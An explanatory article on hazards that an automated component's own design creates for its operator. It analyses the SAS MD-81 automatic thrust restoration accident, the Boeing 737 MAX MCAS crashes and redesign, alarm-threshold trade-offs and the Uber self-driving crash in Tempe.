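# Machine-side failure modes in human-machine systems: how an autonomous component's design can create hazards for its operator

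## What is a machine-side failure?

A machine-side failure is hazardous behaviour caused by a machine's own algorithm, training or settings during a task it shares with a person. The machine may be an autopilot, a driver-assistance system, a robot or an AI agent. The person may be flying with it, supervising it, wearing it or delegating work to it. The failure can occur without any part breaking or the person making an unusual mistake.

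The 1991 crash of a Scandinavian Airlines System (SAS) MD-81 shows how a machine-side failure can happen. On 27 December, the aircraft took off from Stockholm with clear ice on its wings. The ice broke off and damaged the fans of both rear-mounted engines. The right engine began to surge, meaning that the airflow through its compressor kept breaking down, with bangs and heavy vibration. The captain correctly reduced power slightly on that engine, but an automatic function then raised the power on both engines. Swedish investigators, whose findings FAA (2022) reproduces in English, concluded that the extra power made the surging worse and caused the left engine to surge too. Both engines had failed within 78 seconds of flight. The crew glided into a field, where the fuselage broke into three sections. All 129 people on board survived.

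The function was Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR). According to *McDonnell Douglas MD-81*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, many airlines cut thrust sharply after take-off to reduce noise. If one engine then failed, the aircraft could start to descend, so ATR would restore the thrust. It armed itself when the flight guidance was in take-off mode, the aircraft was more than 350 feet up and both engines were below go-around thrust (the power for an abandoned landing). It acted when the pressure ratios of the two engines, a measure of their thrust, differed by 0.25 or more while their rotor speeds differed by at least 7% in the same direction. Because the throttle levers shared a single clutch, ATR moved both forward together. The designers accepted this because they assumed that advancing the lever of a failed engine does no harm. But a surging engine that gets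 more fuel runs hotter and can wreck its turbine. On this flight, the ice had damaged both engines, and ATR worked as designed.

### Two controllers on one process

Safety engineers call anything that acts on a process and receives feedback about the effect a controller. The MD-81's engines had two controllers, the captain and ATR. Both acted through the throttle levers, but the captain got his feedback from instruments, noise and vibration, while ATR used pressure ratios and rotor speeds. A discreet indication on the instrument panel showed that the throttles had gone into an automatic mode, but the vibration made the engine instruments hard to read and neither pilot noticed. ATR had no input indicating why the captain had reduced power.

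In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) draw a task shared by a person and a machine as two loops. The person and the machine each observe, orient, decide and act, possibly at very different speeds. Wherever an action in one loop becomes an observation in the other, the analyst marks an interaction and asks how it could go wrong. The diagram makes it easy to see that each loop can be reasonable given its own inputs and the two can still work against each other.

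The *operator* is the person who shares the task with the machine, such as a pilot, driver, worker, patient or user. *Authority* is how far and how fast the machine may move the controls without the operator's consent. ATR had a lot of authority because it could take both engines to go-around thrust without being asked, as did the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, which could push the nose down against the pilots' inputs.

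### Hazard, harm, fault and limitation

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm in unfavourable circumstances, and *harm* is the injury or other loss. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a method of hazard analysis, illustrates the difference with a nuclear power plant, where a release of radioactive material is a hazard. Whether it kills anyone also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest town, which the plant's engineers do not control. A hazard also differs from its cause. Brake failure, for example, can cause the hazard of a vehicle coming too close to an obstacle, but so can other things. In the SAS case, the hazard was an airliner low over the ground with no thrust, and an open field in the flight path helped limit the harm to injuries.

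A *fault* is a defect in hardware or software, such as a cracked sensor or a coding error, that makes a machine depart from its intended function. A *performance limitation* is a machine's inability to handle a situation well even though nothing in it is broken. The car industry has a separate standard for each. Engineers who apply the older series, ISO 26262, assume the intended function is safe and guard against departures from it. *Road vehicles* (2022), numbered ISO 21448, covers hazardous behaviour in systems without such faults. Its examples of causes include a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly, an algorithm that handles varying sensor inputs poorly, and a decision rule whose behaviour differs from what people expect.

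The distinction between these insufficiencies and faults is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that the insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, meaning design faults that every copy of the product shares. It separates them because the remedies differ. Testing a component against its specification will find a fault, but a component can pass every such test and still endanger the driver if the specification itself is unsafe.

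*Operating conditions* are the range of situations for which designers built and tested the machine; standards call this range the operational design domain. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in coastal Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the cars had to be towed off the deck. Nobody had included a moving ship in the operating conditions. Ideally a machine would detect that it had left its operating conditions and refuse to go on, but this is difficult. For example, a car that may drive itself only in clear weather has to recognise fog, and if it uses an error-prone camera system to do so, it can misjudge whether it is still within its operating conditions.

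### Whose failure is it?

A machine-side failure occurs when the machine's own action, or its failure to act, is wrong for the state of the process. Hazards in a shared task can also start with the person, or in the interaction between the person and the machine. A pilot who forgets a checklist item commits a human error. A display that hides what the machine is doing, or a manual that leaves out a needed step, is an interaction failure, because the person and the machine might each do well enough if the right information passed between them.

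Researchers have not agreed on how to classify such cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reviews earlier schemes and finds that human-factors research locates failure in the structure of a person's action, while robotics research sorts breakdowns by the origin of the fault, by whether they are technical or interactional, or by their effect on trust. Some researchers judge an AI system only by whether it works as advertised, and ATR met that standard.

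Most real accidents fit more than one heading, and the SAS flight fits all of them. The Swedish board named the airline's inadequate procedures for finding and removing ice as the cause and ATR as a contributing factor. Nobody at SAS knew that ATR was on the aircraft, although the manufacturer's manuals described it. The pilots had also not been trained to recognise and stop a surge, and the captain reduced power only slightly, from a pressure ratio of 1.904 to 1.870. The board judged that the engines would probably have survived if the right one had run at sufficiently low thrust while the left kept its setting. The crew could not hold that combination without first disconnecting ATR, which they had never heard of. This is a good reason to count the machine as one of the causes, though not the only one.

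How an investigator labels a case depends on where they draw the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst". Suppose a control rule is safe only if the operator reacts within a second or two. If the operator takes four seconds, one analyst will record a slow reaction and another will record a bad rule, and both descriptions will be accurate.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) contains both kinds of record. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, involving Ford cars in BlueCruise, a mode that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph, and three people died. Neither the cars nor their drivers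 braked. In Philadelphia the sensors detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, and the system requested a warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to use. Safety in those conditions depended on the driver, since Ford said it did not expect current radar and camera systems to recognise a stationary vehicle as a hazard at night and at highway speed.

The board named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. One driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen; the other was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. The board also listed contributing factors, including the car's inability to detect the obstacle in San Antonio and a design that let the driver cruise about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone in Philadelphia. But all six new recommendations went to Ford or federal regulators, and all of them concern the design of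 the cars or the data they record and send.

After the SAS accident, the FAA responded to a hazard in the design by giving pilots a procedure for working around it. It ordered a change to the flight manual so that, when an engine surged, pilots would disengage the automatic throttle, reduce thrust and shut the engine down if the surging continued.

As a rule of thumb, Leveson and Thomas draw the boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. By that rule, a design's need for a quick human reaction falls inside the boundary, because a designer chose it. The Philadelphia driver's drinking falls outside, although a designer can still plan for drivers who drink.

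The same rule also covers some effects that can look like purely human weaknesses, such as *automation surprise*, in which the machine does something the operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator counted on. When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, a soft touchdown and a crosswind kept the switches that sense weight on the wheels from closing. The software therefore kept the thrust reversers locked, to prevent deployment in flight. The pilots expected the reversers to open as they always had, and applied high engine power to stop sooner. With the reversers shut, that power drove the aircraft forward, and it ended up against a highway embankment.

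The other effect is *loss of vigilance*. A person who only monitors a machine that rarely fails will gradually stop monitoring it well. How quickly this happens seems to depend on the design. Research cited by the NTSB found that later versions of one carmaker's system, which steered for longer without interruption, led drivers to do considerably more secondary activities at the wheel than earlier versions did. In a survey of owners, the share who were comfortable treating their partly automated car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. The survey alone proves little, because different brands may attract different buyers, so the comparison between versions of one carmaker's system is better evidence.

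### Where the designer's choices enter

A designer can build a hazard into a machine through its algorithm, its training or its settings. The *algorithm* is the rule that determines which inputs the machine uses and how it responds to them. ATR advanced both levers, including the lever of the engine in trouble, because of its algorithm and a clutch that left little alternative. *Settings* are the values chosen for limits, thresholds and delays. ATR's were the 350 feet, the 0.25 and the 7%. An algorithm can be safe with some settings and dangerous with others, but changing the settings cannot fix every algorithm. Higher thresholds would have made ATR act later or less often, but it would still have fed fuel to a surging engine when it acted.

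*Training* replaces rules that an engineer would otherwise write by hand. The engineer starts with a neural network, which is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, and a procedure for adjusting them. In the simplest case, the network learns from *training data*, a collection of examples with the right answers attached. To build a system that recognises pedestrians, for example, people draw boxes around the objects in many images and label each box. The procedure then adjusts the numbers until the network's answers mostly match the labels.

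A machine that acts, rather than only recognising things, needs a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The policy is often a trained network. One way to get a policy is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The designer writes a *reward*, a score for how well things are going, and lets the machine try actions, often in simulation. Actions that led to high scores become more likely. For example, a designer might reward a robot arm for every part it hands to a worker and subtract a little for the time each one takes. If the score doesn't include how hard the arm pushes the part into the worker's hand, training doesn't favour gentler handovers.

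The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that the data serve as the specification for a learned component. That specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. For inputs not in the data, safety depends on the assumption that similar inputs get similar answers. The component can also learn accidental patterns, as when a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Training tends to favour common cases over rare ones, so the error rate rises when a machine moves to a place where the rare cases are common. Policies from reinforcement learning can be highly effective and still become unstable enough to crash a vehicle. In all these cases the training procedure worked and the network computes exactly what it should, so none of them is a fault in the narrow sense.

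### Six questions about a machine's output

Larwood and colleagues propose six questions for finding weaknesses of this kind before anyone builds the system. They try out their method on an invented case in which an airport gives its air traffic controllers an AI aid that recommends changes to the landing schedule. When an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land, the controller can accept the recommended sequence or work out another.

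A real event inspired the scenario. In December 2023, a Boeing 787 that had crossed the Atlantic gave up waiting to land at Manchester in high winds and, because East Midlands had no room for it, went on to Birmingham. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reports that it broke off its first approach there because of windshear, declared a fuel emergency and landed with less than its final reserve of fuel. An overloaded controller had missed a chance to bring it down earlier.

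The table puts the six questions to the invented aid.

| Property | General question | Put to the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable answer, for a given mix of inputs? | How often would an experienced controller accept the sequence as it stands? |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable answers follow a pattern? | Does it keep sending the same kind of aircraft to the back? |
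| Variability | Does the same input always get the same answer? | If nothing in the traffic has changed, is the sequence the same? |
| Stability | How much does the answer change when the input changes slightly? | Does a ten-second shift in one arrival time reorder the queue? |
| Uncertainty | How does the system treat doubtful inputs, and does it report its own doubt? | Can the controller see that two sequences were almost equally good? |
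| Robustness | Does performance fall off gently at the edge of the operating conditions? | What happens on a day of storms and diversions? |

In the example, the recommended sequence keeps changing while the controller is trying to read it. Larwood and colleagues list this as an instability in the output, next to a related failure in which the controller cannot understand the recommendation in time. They trace it to small changes in the input that reorder the sequence, a stability problem, and to data at the edge of what the designers planned for, a robustness problem. They find two likely results. A controller who meets the failure often may stop looking at the aid (disuse) or follow its advice without understanding it (misuse). An investigator could easily record either one as human error.

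These questions should be kept separate because their remedies differ. A changing sequence looks the same to the controller whether the program is making random choices or arrival times are varying by a few seconds. Removing the randomness cures variability but does nothing for stability. The usual cure for instability is hysteresis, where the machine changes its answer only after the input has moved clearly past the point of change. A lamp that turns green above 50% will flicker when the reading hovers around 50%. If it turns green at 55% and red again only at 45%, it holds steady. Hysteresis also slows the response, which could matter in a fuel emergency. Robustness needs a different remedy, such as a warning near the edge of the operating conditions or a safety margin around them, though Larwood and colleagues admit that the edge may be difficult to detect.

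The method has so far been shown only on a made-up case, and its list of questions is not presented as complete. Even for that case, the six questions leave out whether the operator can understand the answer in the time available and how much authority the component has. The landing aid only recommends, so a controller who distrusts it can ignore it. ATR would have done quite well on variability, because the same readings always produced the same response, but it moved the levers itself, so the captain had no recommendation to reject.

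## How can a control rule that works as written overpower its operator?

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), part of the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, contributed to two crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor gave false readings, and MCAS correctly applied its rule to those readings. That rule allowed it to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could no longer hold it up.

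### What MCAS was for

The *angle of attack* is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The 737 MAX measures it with two small vanes, one on each side of the forward fuselage.

Pilots raise and lower the nose with surfaces at the tail. The *horizontal stabilizer* is a small wing that pivots through about 17 degrees, and its position sets the aircraft's balance, or trim. The *elevators* are flaps on its rear edge that follow the pilot's control column. When the stabilizer is in the right position, the aircraft holds its attitude without force on the column. Otherwise, the pilot has to pull or push continuously, and if the stabilizer is far enough out of position, the elevators cannot compensate.

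The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737 generation, mounted higher and further forward. According to a preliminary version of the FAA's review (2020), these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow when the aircraft was close to a stall or turning hard. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that moved the stabilizer nose-down in those conditions so that the pilot would have to pull harder. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019), the Indonesian safety committee's report on the Lion Air crash, adds that MCAS kept the handling so close to the older model's that pilots needed no simulator training to switch.

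### The rule

As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS worked as follows:

1. It was armed when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were fully retracted.
2. It read the angle of attack from one vane. The aircraft has two flight control computers, which take turns being in charge from flight to flight, and each used only the vane on its own side.
3. It activated when the reading passed a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed.
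4. It then moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, by an amount that depended on the angle of attack and the speed.
5. When the angle of attack fell far enough, it moved the stabilizer back and reset itself.
6. The pilots could stop or reverse it at any time with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. Using the switches also reset it, and five seconds later it could activate again.

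In the original design of MCAS, one activation could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing changed the system to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed, where the stabilizer has less effect and must move further. The limit rose to 2.5 degrees at low speed, about four times the original, and stayed near 0.65 degrees at high speed. Moving the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees takes a little over nine seconds.

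Boeing also had to disable a safeguard whenever MCAS was active. On other 737s, pulling the column back stops any nose-down movement of the stabilizer, but MCAS was meant to act while the pilot was pulling. A pilot who felt the nose drop and pulled back, as any pilot would, could therefore no longer stop the stabilizer that way.

### Three design choices and how they combined

The final version of the FAA's review (2020) identifies three problems in the control rule. A false reading from a single vane could activate MCAS. Releasing the trim switch reset MCAS, which then acted again after five seconds if the reading was still high. Each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount from its current position, with no limit on the total.

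According to KNKT, the reset was based on Boeing's assumption that pilots who used the trim switches would keep trimming until the aircraft was back in balance. The next activation would then start from a safe position. But the software did not check whether the aircraft was in balance, so it treated a one-second press of the switch the same as a full correction.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down by *m* degrees in each cycle and the pilot moves it back by *p* degrees. If it starts at position *s*₀, its position after *n* cycles is

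*s*ₙ = *s*₀ − *n*(*m* − *p*)

Positions are in cockpit-scale units, where one unit is one degree and zero is fully nose-down. If *m* is 2.5, *p* is 1.5 and the stabilizer starts at 6, it is at 1 after five cycles, even though the pilot has undone more than half of every movement. The stabilizer holds its position on average only if *p* equals *m*.

Pilots also trimmed more slowly than MCAS did. On the Lion Air flight, the captain moved the stabilizer 1.6 units in eight seconds, a rate of about 0.2 degrees per second, compared with 0.27 for MCAS. To undo an activation, a pilot therefore had to hold the switch for about a third longer than the activation had lasted.

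A very short correction could be worse than none. If the pilots had left the trim switches alone after the first activation, MCAS would not have reset, and the false reading would have caused no further movement. A one-second press recovered about 0.2 degrees but allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer up to another 2.5 degrees nose-down five seconds later.

### Lion Air 610

The left vane on Lion Air 610 read about 21 degrees higher than the right one from the take-off run onwards. The same vane fed the stall warning and the calculation of the captain's airspeed and altitude. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and it kept shaking for most of the flight. Messages showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

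MCAS stayed inactive while the flaps were extended. When they finished retracting, two minutes later, it ran for about ten seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, which disarmed MCAS. The pilots could not have known this, because nobody had told them that MCAS existed. About three minutes after the first activation, the flaps were retracted again, with no discussion on the cockpit recording, which rearmed MCAS.

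Over the next five minutes it activated 21 times. The captain responded to each activation with nose-up trim, usually for several seconds, and kept the stabilizer at around 5 units. He then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. The table covers the last minute of the flight, starting from the first activation after the handover.

| Seconds | Event | Stabilizer afterwards (units) | Pull on the column |
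|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | MCAS moves the stabilizer for 8 s, starting from 5.4 | 3.4 | |
| 8 | First officer trims nose-up for 1 s | 3.5 | |
| 15 | MCAS acts for about 3 s; first officer trims for 1 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 19 | First officer trims for 4 s | 3.4 | |
| 27 | MCAS acts for 8 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 36 | First officer trims for 2 s | 1.3 | |
| 43 | MCAS acts for 4 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |

In these 47 seconds, MCAS ran for about 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed for 8. Regulations allow a design to require at most 75 pounds of pull, briefly and with both hands, but the force on this flight peaked at 103 pounds. The aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute from an altitude of about 3,500 feet. The flight data ended 54 seconds after the first entry in the table, during another MCAS activation.

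Investigators later recreated the flight in Boeing's engineering simulator. The pilots could control the aircraft as long as they fully countered MCAS with the trim switches. When they used short presses, as the first officer had, the uncorrected nose-down trim built up until they could not hold altitude by pulling on the column. In a separate exercise, one participant described the column as "too heavy" after two full MCAS activations without any correction.

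### The flight the evening before

The same aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the previous evening with the same false reading. The captain compared the instruments, found that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said that the column was too heavy to hold. The captain treated the problem as a runaway stabilizer, a failure for which 737 pilots have a memorised procedure, and cut power to the trim motor with two switches. A few minutes later he restored the power, and the nose-down movements returned almost at once. He cut it again, and the crew used the wheels beside their seats to trim by hand for the rest of the flight. They landed safely after about 96 minutes with the column shaking.

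After the crash, the FAA concluded from this flight that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could diagnose the problem and handle it with existing procedures. On 7 November 2018, it ordered airlines to give pilots a revised version of the runaway-stabilizer procedure. But one successful flight was weak evidence for such a general conclusion, especially as the same aircraft had crashed with a different crew the next morning. The earlier crew also had help from a third pilot, who was riding in the cockpit as a passenger and warned the captain that the aircraft was diving.

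### Ethiopian 302

KNKT summarises the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary findings on the Ethiopian crash. Shortly after take-off, the left vane's reading rose to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed 15.3, and the captain's column began to shake. After the autopilot disengaged, the software commanded nose-down trim four times, and the stabilizer moved three times. The crew countered with electric trim, carried out the runaway-stabilizer checklist and cut power to the motor, but then found that trimming by hand did not work.

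Cutting the power stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so they could undo what MCAS had already done only by turning the hand wheels. These wheels are harder to turn at high speed. Because of concerns about the wheels' role in the accidents, the FAA required Boeing to analyse and test the forces needed to turn them. Boeing showed that these forces met the regulations up to the maximum operating speed, and the revised checklists state that slowing down makes the wheels easier to turn.

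### Maintenance and crew

KNKT also found serious failings outside the design. The left vane on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement, fitted the day before the crash. A repair shop in Florida had worked on it a year earlier. Investigators showed that a technician there could have introduced a constant error by leaving an angle meter in the wrong mode, and that the shop's checks would not have found it. A test after installation should have revealed the error. The engineer in Denpasar said the vane had passed, but he had not recorded the readings, and the photographs he provided as evidence showed a different aircraft.

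The captain of the previous flight reported the disagreeing instruments but not the shaking column or the use of the cutout switches, so the engineers in Jakarta did not look for the real problem. On the accident flight, the first officer took more than a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed and was still reading it while the captain kept countering the trim. Neither pilot recognised a runaway stabilizer. Training records already showed that the first officer had difficulty with manual flying and that the captain needed to improve his teamwork.

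The pilots also lacked an alert that Boeing had intended as standard. The message "AOA DISAGREE" should appear when the two vanes' readings differ by 10 degrees or more for ten seconds. A software error had made it depend on an optional display, which about 20% of airlines bought and Lion Air did not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

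A proper test of the vane, a fuller report or quick use of the cutout switches would probably have prevented the Lion Air crash. But the Ethiopian flight involved a different airline, crew and aircraft with the same control rule, which is the best reason to give the design a large share of the blame.

### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019. *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020) describes the 20-month grounding as the longest of a jetliner in US history. Boeing rewrote the control rule but kept MCAS, because without it the aircraft would not meet the requirements for column feel.

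| Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|
| One vane could activate MCAS | The software compares both vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight |
| Releasing the trim switch reset MCAS | MCAS activates once per episode of high angle of attack, and resets only after the angle has fallen well below the threshold |
| Each command added a set amount, with no limit on the total | The software compares the stabilizer's position with its position at the first activation, and stops while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone |
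| A rare computer failure could move the stabilizer and require a quick response | Each flight control computer checks the other's trim commands and blocks them if they disagree for a total of one second |

The last change deals with a failure that engineers found during the review and that played no part in the crashes. The new software's comparison of the vanes would have been enough to switch MCAS off on both flights, because the readings differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by 59 on the Ethiopian one.

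When the two vanes disagree, the software cannot tell which one is wrong, so it has to disable MCAS. Boeing could accept this because pilots rarely fly in the conditions where MCAS matters, and tests confirmed that the aircraft's stall behaviour meets the rules without it. However, if the electronics detect an electrical failure in one vane, MCAS continues to operate using the other vane alone. If that vane also fails on the same flight, MCAS could still act wrongly, but only once and by no more than 2.5 degrees.

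FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) reports that an independent panel judged the new design safe. The panel left some tasks for later, including improving the priority order for the airspeed-disagreement alert to help pilots decide what to do first when many warnings arrive together.

### Patterns that can recur in other machines

Four weaknesses of the original MCAS could appear in any machine that shares a control with a person.

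The first is reliance on a single input. These vanes rarely fail. In 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, Boeing counted 25 false or genuine stall warnings around take-off on 737s, most of them due to vane failures. KNKT argues that Boeing should still have foreseen such a failure. Boeing could have used both vanes from the start, but in its safety assessment it had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as only "major", two grades below catastrophic, and that rating did not require a second input. The danger is greater when the operator's instruments depend on the same sensor. On the Lion Air flight, one bad vane set off MCAS and also produced the warnings that made MCAS hard to diagnose.

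Another weakness is memory that resets on the wrong event. MCAS treated the release of a switch as a sign that the pilot had finished correcting the trim. Similarly, a robot arm might stop when a worker pushes it away and resume its original movement when the pushing ends. If the worker is still trapped and has only paused for breath, the arm will press again. A safer rule would reset only on evidence that the situation itself has changed, as the new MCAS does when the angle of attack falls.

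Accumulation is a separate problem because steps that are each acceptable can add up to a hazard. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than one because they assumed pilots would trim out each movement. A limit on each command does not protect the operator unless the sum is also limited. The same would be true of an insulin pump that limited each dose but ignored the insulin still active in the patient's body.

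Finally, the original design depended on a quick human response. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight condition within three seconds. By one measure the Lion Air captain did, pulling on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated. But he took about ten seconds to use the trim switch after the first activation and eight seconds after the second. KNKT considers this understandable, because pilots feel the force on the column and respond to that first. Understanding the cause takes much longer. The crew of the previous evening's flight, who did what was needed to survive, took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. For the redesign, the FAA required that after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safety must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

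## What goes wrong when thresholds and timings are set badly?

A machine that monitors for danger rarely has conclusive evidence of it. Its designers have to choose how strong the evidence must be before the machine acts (the threshold) and often how long it waits before acting. If the threshold is too low, the machine brakes, stops or sounds an alarm when nothing is wrong (a *false alarm*). If the threshold is too high or the delay too long, it fails to act in time in a real emergency (a *miss*). With the same sensors and software, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

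### When is it worth intervening?

Let c_f be the cost of a false intervention, c_m the cost of a miss, and p the probability that the danger is real, given what the sensors show. If the machine intervenes, it pays c_f only when there was no danger, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c_f. If it holds back, the expected cost is p·c_m. Intervening is cheaper when

(1 − p)c_f < p·c_m

which rearranges to

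p > c_f / (c_f + c_m)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false intervention, the machine should intervene when the probability of danger exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore act even on a suspicion that is wrong 999 times in 1,000. If the two errors are equally bad, it should wait until danger is more likely than not.

The threshold depends heavily on how severe each kind of error is, which designers usually have to estimate. Braking hard in front of a lorry that is following closely is dangerous. If a false intervention is scored at 50 instead of 1, the threshold rises to nearly 5%. The formula also assumes that an intervention always works. If it prevents the harm only half the time, holding back is only 500 worse than acting, and the threshold doubles.

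The right threshold also depends on the operator. Suppose an alert person would catch 99% of the dangers the machine doesn't act on. The expected cost of not acting then falls from 1,000 to 10, and the threshold rises to 1/11, about 9%. But if the person looks away a third of the time and misses every danger that arises then, the expected cost is about 333, and the threshold should be 0.3%. A designer who wrongly assumed the operator was always alert would set the threshold thirty times too high.

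### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a car meets one real emergency in 10,000 km, detects it, and also gives 20 false alarms over the same distance. Then only one of its 21 alarms, just under 5%, is real.

This detector is very accurate. At an average of 50 km/h, 10,000 km takes 200 hours. In that time, a system that checks the road ten times a second makes 7.2 million checks, so 20 false alarms amount to one error in 360,000 checks. Most alarms are false because safe moments vastly outnumber dangerous ones. To make half of the alarms real, the designers would have to cut the error rate to one in 7.2 million checks.

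The threshold rule leaves out how earlier alarms affect the person who hears the next one. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 1,000, the rule favors giving 20 false alarms for each real one, because the false alarms do 20 units of harm and the real one prevents 1,000. But a driver who has had 20 false warnings may well ignore the next one, and a real warning prevents no harm if the driver ignores it. Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's trust in the same way, but a driver who is tired of it may switch it off.

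Designers who expect this can desensitize the machine instead by raising the threshold, making the machine wait for confirmation, or limiting how strongly it may act. Uber's engineers used the last two methods in the experimental self-driving cars the company tested in Arizona.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The road was dry and lit by street lights. A single operator sat at the wheel to take over if needed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own data.

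The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study from the same investigation, explains why. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal of its class, such as following a lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

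The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still use a pedestrian's measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
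| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
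| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around it no longer possible |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Operator takes the wheel |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, and her earlier positions would have shown it. As with the MCAS reset, the wrong event cleared the machine's memory. The system should have kept her earlier positions when it reclassified her.

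The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second, to give itself time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. After that second, it would brake up to the two limits only if this would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second wait because false alarms might cause the car to make extreme manoeuvres.

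At 43 mph, a car covers about 19 metres in a second. Based on the logged speeds, Herzberg was about 22 metres ahead of the car when the second began and less than 4 metres ahead when it ended.

Stopping a car from speed *v* within distance *d* requires braking at *v*²/2*d*. At the start of the wait, that was about 8.4 metres per second squared, above Uber's limit but slightly below the 9 that police found the car could achieve on that road. By the end, it was about 45, which no car can manage. If an obstacle stays in the car's path, waiting can only increase the braking required. If the braking required was over the limits before the wait, it would still be over them afterwards, and the third setting would then rule out hard braking. Together, these settings meant that the car would never brake hard for such an obstacle in an emergency, unless the obstacle moved or the software found a way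 around it.

Removing the wait would not necessarily have saved Herzberg. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have needed more than a second to reach full permitted force. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that immediate braking within the limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The failure to predict her path mattered more, because it used up the four seconds before the wait. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. When the company ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

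The Volvo also came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the braking would have worked. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with the same model of car and a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

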